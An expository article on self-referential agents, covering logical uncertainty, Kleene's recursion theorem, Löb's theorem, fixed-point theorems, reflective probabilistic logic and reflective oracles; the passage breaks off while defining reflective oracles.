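# Self-referential utility-maximising agents: how an agent can put numbers on statements about its own computation and act on them

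## Agents that contain a description of themselves

A self-referential utility-maximising agent is a program that assigns values to its options and outputs the option with the highest value, in a world that includes the program itself. Some of what it evaluates therefore refers to the agent. A sentence or numerical formula is self-referential if its truth or value depends on what the agent computes about it. Examples are a share price that moves with the agent's forecast of it, and the sentence "the agent will turn down this offer" when the agent consults that sentence before deciding. The study of such agents takes its idea of a best option from decision theory and its account of self-reference from mathematical logic, mostly from results that logicians proved between 1931 and 1955 while working on the foundations of mathematics.

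### Expected utility and facts that are already settled

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility, which is the average of an outcome's worth to the agent, weighted by the agent's probabilities. Suppose option A pays 10 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, option B pays 4 for certain, and the agent cares about money and nothing else. Then A is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, and the agent takes A. In general the expected utility of an option *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P<sub>a</sub>(*o*) × U(*o*), where U(*o*) is the worth of the outcome and P<sub>a</sub>(*o*) is the probability the agent gives it if it picks *a*. (That small "if" causes a good deal of trouble once the agent can reason about what it is in fact going to pick.)

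Textbook probabilities usually concern things the agent has not observed, like tomorrow's weather or a card lying face down. An agent can also be uncertain about the result of a computation it cannot carry out. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of an agent choosing between a sure 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10<sup>100</sup>-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The definition of π fixes the digit, but the agent cannot compute it, and no observation of the world would help. Standard Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every fact that follows from what it already knows, so under that theory the agent should work out the digit and choose accordingly, which no real machine can do. The sensible course is to assign probability 1/2 to the digit being 1, value the bet at 0.5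 and take the 0.6.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that computation or proof settles but that the agent has not worked out. An agent can be logically uncertain about its own choice. If the agent is a deterministic program with fixed inputs, its output is as settled as any digit of π, but the agent does not know that output while it is still deliberating. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice before making it, which is odd and also causes problems.

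### Inside the world and outside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two agents. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold every game he might be playing in his head, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He can therefore choose well by imagining the result of each input to the function and picking the input that scores highest. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is outside its world in the same way.

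Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of embedded agents like her: they have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Emmy therefore has no function to feed inputs into. Which action she takes is a fact about the environment, and she takes only one, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare that action with the others.

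Because Emmy is smaller than her environment, it can also contain copies of her. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, then a conclusion that one reaches about the other is also a conclusion about itself. A predictor that has studied Emmy's source code has a similar effect, since what she expects it to do depends on what she expects to do herself. Ordinary opponents also have this effect. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, players in a strategic game try to predict each other, and one player may benefit from acting in a way that makes another's belief about it false.

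### How a program gets hold of its own source code

It might seem that a program could never contain a complete description of itself, since the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on. Programmers refute this for amusement. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code, and here is one in Python, from the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes:

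```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap (the `%r`). The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The program avoids the regress by using the same text twice, once as instructions for what to print and once as the material to print.

Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, extends the trick from printing to any computation. Here ⟨N⟩ means the text of a program N, and AB means the program that runs A and then runs B on A's output. For any text *s*, there is a program P<sub>s</sub> that writes *s* in front of its input. There is also a program R that replaces any ⟨N⟩ at the front of its input with the text of P<sub>⟨N⟩</sub>N. Suppose M is any program that expects a program's text along with its ordinary input *x*, and let Q be P<sub>⟨RM⟩</sub>RM. When Q starts on *x*, its first part writes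 ⟨RM⟩ in front of *x*. Then R replaces ⟨RM⟩ with the text of P<sub>⟨RM⟩</sub>RM, which is the text of Q. Finally, M runs with Q's source code and *x* as its input. A designer can therefore include the step "obtain your own source code" in any program.

A closely related form of the theorem applies to any computable procedure *f* that turns programs into programs. For every such *f*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains, some program *n* computes exactly the same function as the program *f*(*n*). The texts of the two programs may differ. For example, if programs are numbered and *f* adds one to the number, then *n* never equals *f*(*n*), but some program still computes the same function as the next program in the list.

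No program can correctly predict the behaviour of every program that can obtain its own source code. Suppose a program T correctly decides, for every program and input, whether the program will accept the input. We could then write a program that obtains its own source code, runs T on that code and its input, and does the opposite of what T predicts. T would be wrong about that program, so no such T exists.

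### Sentences that refer to themselves

What the recursion theorem does for programs, the diagonal lemma does for sentences. Every formula of arithmetic can serve as an object of arithmetic, because logicians assign each formula a code number that acts as its name. The lemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) states it, is that in any theory extending basic arithmetic, for every formula φ(*x*) there is a sentence ψ such that the theory proves

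ψ ↔ φ(⟨ψ⟩),

where ⟨ψ⟩ is the code number of ψ. Read φ(*x*) as "*x* has such-and-such a property", and ψ is equivalent to the claim that ψ has that property. Strictly speaking ψ is a statement about numbers and contains no "this sentence", but for the purposes of proof it behaves as though it did.

The best known self-referential sentence is the liar: "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then what it says holds, so it is not true; if it is not true, then what it says holds, so it is true. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", produces no contradiction, but nothing settles whether it is true or false. The liar paradox can also arise without a sentence that mentions itself directly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), Max claims that what Agnes says is true, while Agnes claims that what Max says is not true, and the two claims together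 produce the contradiction.

Tarski's theorem uses the liar paradox to show that no consistent theory that includes arithmetic can contain a truth predicate for its own sentences. A truth predicate is a predicate T such that, for every sentence φ of the language, φ holds exactly when T(⟨φ⟩) does. If the theory contained one, the diagonal lemma would supply a sentence λ equivalent to "not T(⟨λ⟩)", and λ would be true if and only if it was not.

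Provability is different from truth, since arithmetic can define its own provability predicate. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what happens to a sentence equivalent to its own provability, a sort of truth-teller for proofs. Martin Löb's answer was that every such sentence is provable. Löb's theorem, in the general form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, is that if a theory such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) proves "if S is provable, then S", it proves S. With □ for "it is provable that":

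□(□S → S) → □S.

By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove "if S is provable, then S" only when it also proves S. For example, a theory that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. A sound theory therefore cannot prove every statement of this form, although one would expect it to, since its methods are reliable.

Patrick LaVictoire argued that Löb's theorem matters to people designing agents because it shows the basic kind of self-reference at work when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. He wrote this in the introduction to a technical report announced in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that made much use of the theorem. An agent that acts on proofs about its own actions can, through Löb's theorem, find a proof that leads it to choose the worse option.

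### Why a ban would not work

One way to avoid the liar paradox is to forbid sentences that attribute truth or untruth to themselves. Tarski did this with a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate that applies only to sentences of the languages below it.

Tarski's hierarchy also excludes harmless sentences. In Saul Kripke's 1975 example, Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Jones asserts that most of what Nixon says about Watergate is false. Each statement would have to stand at a higher level than the other, so neither can be made in the hierarchy. Yet both are easy to assess in nearly all circumstances. They become paradoxical only if the other things the two men have said happen to balance in a particular way.

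That example raises a deeper difficulty for a ban, because the trouble may lie in the facts rather than the wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a case due to Charles Parsons, in which someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard without realising that the room is room 101. Checking the grammar would not reveal the problem. Similarly, an agent might estimate how much a stranger's program will pay out without knowing that the program contains a copy of the agent. Even if a designer removed every mention of the agent from the agent's own vocabulary, the program would still contain the copy.

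Removing the vocabulary that makes self-reference possible would also be hard. The diagonal lemma requires only enough arithmetic to describe strings of symbols, and the recursion theorem requires only an ordinary programming language. An agent too weak for either would be too weak to reason about other programs at all. If it leaves out the copies, predictors and rivals around it, its model of the world will be wrong.

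### A number that mentions itself

So the agent has to put values on expressions that refer to those same values. In the simplest version, a machine issues a ticket with a formula printed on it. The agent writes down an estimate *v*, between 0 and 1, of what the ticket will pay. The machine then puts *v* into the formula and pays the result. The estimate is correct if the payment equals *v*.

Suppose the formula is 1 − *v*. An agent that writes 0.3 receives 0.7, and one that writes 0.9 receives 0.1. The only correct estimate is 1/2, the solution of *v* = 1 − *v*. This is a numerical version of the liar paradox. It has a solution because the agent can write numbers between 0 and 1. If the agent could write only 0 for "false" and 1 for "true", neither would be correct, because the formula turns each into the other.

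If the formula is just *v*, which is the truth-teller, every estimate is correct. Neither evidence nor further calculation will narrow the range of correct estimates.

For *v*<sup>2</sup> there are two correct estimates, 0 and 1. They are not equally easy to reach. Suppose the agent starts from a guess, works out what the ticket would pay, takes that as its new guess, and repeats. From 0.9 it moves to 0.81, then about 0.66, then about 0.43, and so on down towards 0; only a guess of exactly 1 stays at 1. (The same procedure applied to 1 − *v* goes from 0.3 to 0.7 and back again for ever, although a correct answer exists halfway between.)

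The last ticket pays 1 if the agent's estimate of its value, *v*, is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Any estimate below 1/2 is therefore too low, and any estimate of 1/2 or more is too high. No estimate is correct, so allowing values between 0 and 1 does not help here.

For each ticket, the correct estimates are the fixed points of the printed formula, which are the values that the formula maps to themselves. A fixed point here is a belief that stays correct once the agent holds it. The first three formulas are continuous, meaning that they have no jumps, but the last one is not. Each formula can be drawn as a curve in a square, with *v* along the bottom and the payment up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the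 right edge, so an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere. The last formula's curve runs along the top of the square and drops to the bottom at 1/2, jumping over the diagonal without ever meeting it.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to any finite number of dimensions. Every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point, where "convex" means that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. An agent needs the higher dimensions when several expressions refer to one another. Give Max's claim the value *m* and Agnes's the value *a*. Max's claim requires *m* = *a* and Agnes's requires *a* = 1 − *m*, so the fixed point is *m* = *a* = 1/2. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one such assignment exists, but it does not guarantee that the assignment is unique or provide a quick way to find it.

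In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to rules that assign to each point a set of permitted values instead of a single one. If the points form a closed, bounded, convex set, each set of permitted values is non-empty and convex, and the graph of the rule is closed (it includes its own limit points), then some point belongs to the set that the rule assigns to it. The extended theorem applies to the last ticket if the payments stay the same below and above 1/2, but any payment from 0 to 1 is permitted at exactly 1/2. The drop in the graph then becomes a vertical line that crosses the diagonal, so 1/2 is a fixed point. If only the payments 0 and 1 were permitted at 1/2, the graph would still be closed, but the set of permitted payments would not be convex and there would be no fixed point.

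This changes the ticket. The original ticket paid exactly 0 at 1/2, so Kakutani's theorem does not guarantee a correct estimate for an agent that holds it. The theorem does identify the change that would make a correct estimate possible. One would exist if the machine tossed a fair coin at 1/2, paying 1 on heads and 0 on tails, because its average payment there would be 1/2. One would also exist if the machine read *v* slightly imprecisely, so that its average payment fell steeply but continuously from 1 to 0 as *v* rose from 0.49 to 0.51. If the machine reads *v* perfectly and never randomises, no estimate is correct.

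## Giving probabilities to sentences about their own probability

An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences can face a sentence that works like the last of those tickets. If the agent's language contains a symbol P for its own probabilities, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "P gives this sentence a value below 1/2". As with the ticket, no value is correct. Replacing truth with probability therefore does not by itself avoid Tarski's theorem. Values between 0 and 1 can handle the plain liar sentence, but a language that can compare probabilities with thresholds also contains sentences whose truth value jumps when their probability crosses a threshold.

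Logicians have mostly responded to Tarski either by accepting his hierarchy or by leaving some sentences undefined, neither true nor false. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took a different approach in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). In their introduction, quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, they object to undefined sentences because the language has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and because nothing limits how many are. Their agent keeps classical logic, in which every sentence is true or false, but replaces the truth predicate with a symbol for its own probabilities, which it knows to any precision short of perfect. This is much the same fix as having the machine read *v* slightly imprecisely.

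### Coherent probabilities

We start with a theory T, such as the usual axioms of set theory, whose language can code its own sentences and name the rational numbers. We then add a symbol P for a function from the code numbers of sentences to numbers. The axioms of T do not mention P, so they allow it to be any such function. We write *p*(φ), outside the language, for the number the agent actually assigns to a sentence φ, and P(⟨φ⟩) for the expression inside the language that should refer to that number. Most of the difficulty is in making the two agree.

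The assignment *p* is coherent if it comes from a weighting of possible worlds. A world (logicians call it a model) settles the truth of every sentence in the language, including those that contain P, and the probability of φ is the total weight of the worlds in which φ is true. It follows that all values lie between 0 and 1, that tautologies get 1, that logically equivalent sentences get the same value, and that for any φ and ψ

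*p*(φ) = *p*(φ and ψ) + *p*(φ and not ψ).

These rules are also sufficient. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains how to build a random world from any *p* that obeys them. The procedure goes through the sentences in a fixed order, skipping any that earlier choices have settled. For each remaining sentence, a biased coin toss decides whether to add the sentence or its negation. The chance of adding the sentence is its probability given everything added so far. The finished list implies φ with probability exactly *p*(φ).

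The agent must also give probability 1 to every axiom of T, and hence to every theorem. It is therefore logically omniscient, and can be uncertain only about what T can neither prove nor disprove, such as the values of P.

Coherence alone does not make P refer to the agent's probabilities. Because T contains no information about P, an agent could follow all the rules above and still be wrong about its own probabilities. For example, it could give probability 1 to φ and probability 0 to "P(⟨φ⟩) = 1".

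### The reflection principle and the 0.3 sentence

Christiano and his co-authors rule this out with a reflection principle. For every sentence φ, including those that contain P, and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

if *a* < *p*(φ) < *b*, then *p*(*a* < P(⟨φ⟩) < *b*) = 1.

If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.62, it is certain that P("rain") lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201. The principle works backwards too, with a small change at the edges. If the agent gives any positive probability to P(⟨φ⟩) lying from *a* to *b* inclusive, then *p*(φ) does lie in that range. (Were *p*(φ) below *a*, the agent would be certain that P(⟨φ⟩) was below *a*.)

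When Yudkowsky announced the result, in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), he illustrated it with a sentence about a probability of 30%. Let G be a sentence for which T proves

G ↔ P(⟨G⟩) < 0.3.

Suppose the agent gives G a probability of 0.2. Since 0.2 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the agent is certain that P(⟨G⟩) is between 0.1 and 0.3. It is therefore certain of G, so *p*(G) is 1, which contradicts the assumed value of 0.2. Any other value below 0.3 also leads to a contradiction. If the agent instead gives G a probability of 0.4, it is certain that P(⟨G⟩) is between 0.3 and 0.5. It is therefore certain that G is false, so *p*(G) is 0, which contradicts the assumed value of 0.4, and the same argument rules out every other value above 0.3.

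Neither argument applies at exactly 0.3. Any open interval that contains 0.3 extends to both sides of it, so the principle makes the agent certain that P(⟨G⟩) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and in every narrower open interval around 0.3, but the agent must remain unsure whether the value is below 0.3. G is equivalent to "P(⟨G⟩) is below 0.3", so a coherent agent must give both the same probability. It therefore gives probability 0.3 to P(⟨G⟩) being below 0.3, and 0.7 to P(⟨G⟩) being 0.3 or more.

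An outsider who knows that *p*(G) is exactly 0.3 can see that it is not below 0.3. If the agent knew this too, the contradiction would return. Suppose the principle required the agent to be certain that P(⟨φ⟩) = *r* whenever *p*(φ) = *r*. An agent with *p*(G) = 0.3 would then be certain that P(⟨G⟩) is not below 0.3, so *p*(G) would have to be 0, and no possible value for *p*(G) would remain. Replacing the open intervals with closed ones has the same effect, since *a* and *b* could then both be 0.3.

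In *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), Catrin Campbell-Moore proves a general version of this conflict between the probability axioms and exact introspection. Michael Caie took the conflict as a reason to question the axioms. Christiano and his co-authors instead keep the axioms and allow introspection to be off by an infinitesimal.

### Why such an assignment exists

So far we have only shown that one attempt to refute 0.3 fails. The agent has to assign probabilities to infinitely many sentences, many of them about one another, and it is not obvious that any assignment can meet all the requirements at once. The proof that one exists uses Kakutani's theorem and goes as follows.

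1. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments that give the axioms of T probability 1. Each is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one entry per sentence. A is not empty: since T is consistent it has a model, and giving 1 to whatever is true in that model and 0 to everything else is a coherent assignment. A is convex, because an average of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is also compact, which is the property that "closed and bounded" secures in finitely many dimensions. This follows from Tychonoff's theorem on products of compact spaces, together with the fact that each rule of coherence involves only a few entries of the list.
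2. For each assignment *q* in A, write down every sentence of the form *a* < P(⟨φ⟩) < *b* for which *a* < *q*(φ) < *b* holds. Together these sentences describe *q* to every finite precision.
3. Let *f*(*q*) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to everything in the description of *q*. These are the agents that believe P to be *q*, whatever their own probabilities are.
4. The set *f*(*q*) is never empty. Take a model of T and interpret P as *q*. The axioms of T do not mention P, so they remain true, and the truths of this model form an assignment that belongs to *f*(*q*). The set is convex for the same reason as A.
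5. The graph of *f* is closed. Suppose *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub>, … approach *q*, and *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, … approach *p*, with each *p*<sub>n</sub> in *f*(*q*<sub>n</sub>). If *q*(φ) lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then so does *q*<sub>n</sub>(φ) from some point on. From that point *p*<sub>n</sub> gives probability 1 to *a* < P(⟨φ⟩) < *b*, and therefore *p* does as well.
6. By Kakutani's theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, some *p* belongs to *f*(*p*). This agent believes P to be *p*, which is the reflection principle.

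Exact knowledge would break the proof at the fifth step. If *q*<sub>n</sub>(φ) takes the values 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on, agents with exact knowledge of these values would all be certain that P(⟨φ⟩) is below 0.3. The agent in the limit would be certain of this too, even though the limiting value is exactly 0.3.

The proof does not give a way to calculate *p*, and no program can approximate a coherent assignment to any desired precision. Such a program could sort sentences into two bins, with every theorem of T in the "yes" bin and every sentence that T refutes in the "no" bin. This sorting is impossible for the same reason that perfectly predicting programs is impossible. A program could look up which bin holds the sentence "this program outputs 1", then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". T can prove what the program outputs by following the computation, so the sentence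 would be in the wrong bin.

### Truth-tellers and Löb's theorem

The proof does not provide a unique answer either. Campbell-Moore adapts an example in which a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt can stop you from doing a handstand. You will manage it if and only if you believe, to degree 1/2 or more, that you will. The matching sentence H is a probabilistic truth-teller:

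H ↔ P(⟨H⟩) ≥ 1/2.

An agent that gives H a probability above 1/2 is certain that P(⟨H⟩) is above 1/2, so it is certain of H and *p*(H) is 1. An agent that gives H a probability below 1/2 is certain that H is false, so *p*(H) is 0. Both values are possible, because the existence proof still works if we start from only the assignments that give H probability 1, or only those that give it 0. Two agents can therefore be equally coherent and equally accurate about themselves but disagree completely about H. The value 1/2 is also possible, in which case the agent is unsure whether P(⟨H⟩) is just below 1/2.

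Löb's theorem settles the proof version of the truth-teller, Henkin's sentence, by showing that it is provable. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, the blogger qmaurmann (2014) looked for a probabilistic version of the theorem to analyse probabilistic truth-tellers. The obvious version replaces "S is provable" with "P(⟨S⟩) is at least 0.99". Under this version, an agent certain of "if P(⟨S⟩) is at least 0.99, then S" would also be certain of S.

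That version is false for any reflective agent. Let S be 0 = 1. The agent gives it probability 0, so by the reflection principle the agent is certain that P(⟨0 = 1⟩) is below 0.01. It is then certain of "if P(⟨0 = 1⟩) is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. The theorem would make it certain that 0 = 1. What the agent gains here is considerable: it can be certain that it does not believe 0 = 1, whereas Peano arithmetic cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable. (Provability in T itself still obeys Löb's theorem. Only the probabilities escape it.)

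Löb's proof fails for probabilities at the step that corresponds to going from "S is provable" to "it is provable that S is provable". If P(⟨S⟩) is at least 0.99, the agent can at best become nearly certain that P(⟨S⟩) is at least 0.99 minus some small positive amount, whereas the proof requires the same threshold of 0.99.

Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem, avoids this step. The lemma is that if a theory proves □(□S → S) → S, it also proves S. S trivially implies □S → S, so □S implies □(□S → S), which by assumption implies S. Thus □S → S is a theorem. The theory can prove that its theorems are provable, so □(□S → S) is also a theorem, and by the assumption so is S. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) extends the argument to probabilities above a threshold, and uses it to get a group of agents to cooperate when each is only fairly confident about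 the others. Its author later called the framing somewhat confused but stood by some of the underlying ideas.

### What the agent gets wrong about itself

Consider now a sentence N equivalent to "the agent is not certain of this sentence", or in symbols

N ↔ P(⟨N⟩) < 1.

If *p*(N) were below 1, the agent would be certain that P(⟨N⟩) is below 1. It would then be certain of N, so *p*(N) would be 1, which is a contradiction. Therefore *p*(N) is 1, and the agent is wrongly certain that it is not certain of N. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one of the paper's authors was willing to accept errors of this size, and said that programmers do not rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers anyway.

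The error still prevents the agent from believing its own reflection principle. Let I be the statement, inside the language, that P is coherent and that whenever *a* < P(⟨φ⟩) < *b*, P gives probability 1 to "*a* < P(⟨φ⟩) < *b*". Suppose I and N are both true. By N, P(⟨N⟩) is below 1. By I, P then gives probability 1 to "P(⟨N⟩) is below 1". This is equivalent to N, so P(⟨N⟩) is 1, which contradicts N. Therefore I implies that N is false. But the agent gives N probability 1, so it must give I probability 0.

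*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reaches the same impossibility result in a different way. The post came out of a plan to have an agent start by giving its own reflection principle a small probability and raise it by repeated conditioning. The plan fails because the probability has to be 0, and an agent can't condition on a sentence with probability 0. The post also reports that some coherent assignments give I probability 1, but they violate the reflection principle.

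A much weaker demand still leads to a contradiction when it becomes an axiom. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) takes a minimal theory of probability and adds only that an agent certain of φ is certain that it is certain of φ. Let N be the sentence "the agent is not certain of N". If the agent is certain of N, the new axiom makes it certain that it is certain of N, and therefore certain that N is false. It cannot be certain of both N and its negation, so it is not certain of N. This proves N, and since the agent is certain of whatever the theory proves, it is also certain of N, which is a contradiction. The paper adds that the principle may still be true of an agent in some models of the minimal theory, though it cannot be a theorem.

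The agent is certain that P(⟨N⟩) is below 1. By the reflection principle, it is also certain that P(⟨N⟩) is above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. In the agent's possible worlds, P(⟨N⟩) therefore falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than 1/*n* for every ordinary positive whole number *n*. A reader of Yudkowsky's post worked this out with a similar sentence, and the authors agreed.

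The agent is certain that P(⟨N⟩) is below 1 − 1/*n* for some positive whole number *n*, but for each particular *n* it is certain that P(⟨N⟩) is not below 1 − 1/*n*. Logicians call this omega-inconsistency. No ordinary contradiction follows, because a proof can check only finitely many cases, but the agent's beliefs cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers. Campbell-Moore calls an assignment N-additive if the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that at least one number up to *n* has it. The agent's assignment is not N-additive, because the first probability is 1 and the limit is 0.

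A better construction would not necessarily help. Campbell-Moore uses a theorem that Vann McGee proved in 1985, about a sentence γ which says that at least one claim in an infinite list is false. The first claim is that the agent is certain of γ, and each later claim is that the agent is certain of the claim before it. Suppose the agent's certainties are consistent and closed under logic, and that if it is certain of each case φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … it is certain of "for all *n*, φ(*n*)". If γ were false, every claim in the list would be true, so the agent would be certain of each claim and therefore of all of them together. It would then be certain that γ is false. But by the first claim it would also be certain of γ, which contradicts consistency, so γ is true. If the agent is also certain of these assumptions, certain that it is certain of them, and so on, then γ and every claim in the list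 can be proved, even though γ says that at least one of those claims is false.

The same gap appears when sentences have degrees of truth instead of probabilities. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic with a continuum of truth values, the liar sentence gets the value 1/2, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that values exist for any finite collection of quantifier-free sentences. In 1994 Greg Restall found an infinite collection for which this fails. *Infinitesimally False* proposes adding infinitesimals to the logic so that Restall's sentence falls short of full truth by an infinitely small amount. According to the paper, this repair may limit how many numbers the theory can talk about, in which case the theory might no longer contain its own truth predicate.

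### A formula in place of the bare symbol

In the original result, P is an undefined symbol. A real agent has source code and should be able to reason about it. Christiano therefore asked whether a formula of arithmetic or set theory could define a probability assignment that is reflective about that formula.

If an arithmetical formula defines the probability assignment, the assignment will have to tolerate omega-inconsistency. An N-additive assignment gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) points out that an arithmetical formula defining such an assignment would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem forbids. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, who studied these assignments, required only that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences be definable. That would leave out statements about what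 a program outputs, which an agent needs in order to reason about itself.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat that answers Christiano's question. The difficulty is in the fourth step of the existence proof. The set *f*(*q*) was never empty because T placed no constraints on P, so P could always be interpreted as *q*. But T may well prove things about a formula D. If T proves, for instance, that D gives some sentence a value above 1/2, then no coherent assignment can give probability 1 to D being a *q* that gives that sentence a value below 1/2.

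Eisenstat and his co-author solve this by making D unpredictable to T. D first searches for a proof in T that D avoids a particular behaviour, meaning a finite list of sentences with a range of values for each. If D finds a proof, it behaves in the way the proof ruled out. Otherwise it outputs a fixed point of *f*. Suppose T did prove that D avoids some behaviour. D would find the first such proof and behave in the way it ruled out, T could verify this, and T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it rules out no behaviour of D. The set *f*(*q*) is then never empty, Kakutani's theorem applies, and D's search finds no proof.

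One version of the construction uses set theory to pick out the fixed point. A second version needs only a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any program will ever stop. This version starts with a theory in which a new symbol is coherent and reflects D. It then goes through all sentences one by one, using the oracle to check whether each is consistent with the theory and adding those that are. The completed theory determines each probability to within any margin, and D outputs the nearest real number, discarding any infinitesimal difference. An ordinary program can imitate a halting oracle by guessing and revising its guesses. Its output eventually settles, although the program can never signal that this has happened, which is what "limit-computable" means. No coherent assignment is computable outright, so this is close to the best possible.

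But T then cannot prove even that D obeys the rules of probability, since that would rule out some behaviours. The post regards this as a drawback for an agent meant to reason concretely about itself, and leaves open whether some reflective assignment can avoid it. A less worried reply under the post suggested that an agent with no false certainties about itself could learn how it behaves by observation, provided someone finds a weaker reflection principle to which it can give a positive probability. Logical inductors are fully computable, but their probabilities only approach the threshold over time, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows for sentences like G.

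### Sentences without a sharp probability

Campbell-Moore lets some sentences have no definite truth value, an option that Christiano and his co-authors had rejected. She starts with a set of worlds, each of which has a weighting over worlds that represents what the agent believes in that world. If someone draws a blue, yellow or red ball and tells the agent only that it is not yellow, the agent's weighting gives 1/2 to the blue world and 1/2 to the red one. A natural rule is that "φ has probability at least *r*" is true in a world if that world's weighting gives a total of at least *r* to the worlds where φ is true.

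This rule fails in the simplest case, where a single world carries all the weight. Every true sentence then has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0, so "has probability 1" is a truth predicate and the liar paradox returns. Campbell-Moore proves that the rule also fails with any finite number of worlds if the numbers in those worlds are the ordinary ones. It fails, too, wherever the agent is certain of its own weighting.

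Her solution adapts Kripke's theory of truth. At the start, no sentence about probability has a truth value. "φ has probability at least *r*" becomes true in a world once the worlds where φ is definitely true have a total weight of at least *r*, and becomes false once the worlds where φ is definitely false have a total weight of more than 1 − *r*. Settling some sentences allows others to be settled, and no sentence ever loses its truth value. The process continues, through infinitely many stages if necessary, until it reaches a fixed point where nothing changes. Some sentences may still be undecided there. The agent gives such a sentence a range of probabilities, from the weight of the worlds where it is definitely true to 1 minus the weight of the worlds where it is definitely false.

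This process never makes the 0.3 sentence true or false in any world. The sentence could become true in one world only after becoming false in others, and false only after becoming true in others, so its probability range stays at 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore's earlier article, *How to express self-referential probability*, describes sentences of this kind, for which the agent can assert only that the probability is at least 0 and at most 1. The reflective agent, by contrast, is certain that its probability for G is above 0.2999 and below 0.3001.

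The tautology "λ or not λ" also does not get probability 1 when λ is the liar sentence, because it is then undecided. Campbell-Moore keeps a modified form of introspection by adding a truth predicate. If it is *true* that φ has probability at least *r*, the agent must be certain that φ has probability at least *r*. For the paradoxical sentences, neither the claim about probability nor its negation is true, so the principle does not apply.

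In exchange, the worlds in her theory contain only the ordinary whole numbers, with no infinitesimals. But her axioms need the omega-rule to describe those worlds completely. This rule allows one to infer "for all *n*, φ(*n*)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. No machine can carry out that inference, just as no machine can compute the reflective agent's probabilities. Her thesis also develops a theory that keeps classical logic and sharp probabilities by revising the probabilities through an infinite sequence of stages, but there is no good reason to treat any particular stage as the correct one.

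## Oracles that answer questions about programs that consult them

To choose an action, an agent mostly needs to know the output of certain programs, such as a rival, a predictor, or a simulation of its whole world. It does not need a probability for every sentence of set theory. It could run those programs, but this fails if they also run the agent. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose each player is a program that has the other's source code and runs it before choosing. The first then runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever chooses.

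A halting oracle answers questions only about programs that don't consult an oracle, so it doesn't cover a player that consults it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs with access to that same oracle. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random.

### The rule and the contrary program

The programs here output 0 or 1. They can toss coins with any rational bias and can call an oracle O, so their output may be random. A query is a pair (M, *p*), where M is a program and *p* is a rational threshold between 0 and 1. Assume for now that M halts with probability 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every such query:

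- when M outputs 1 with probability above *p*, O answers 1;
- when M outputs 1 with probability below *p*, O answers 0;
- when the probability is exactly *p*, O may give either answer, or pick one at random with any bias.

The rule uses M's output probabilities when M runs with O itself. O's answers to separate calls are independent, even when the query is the same.

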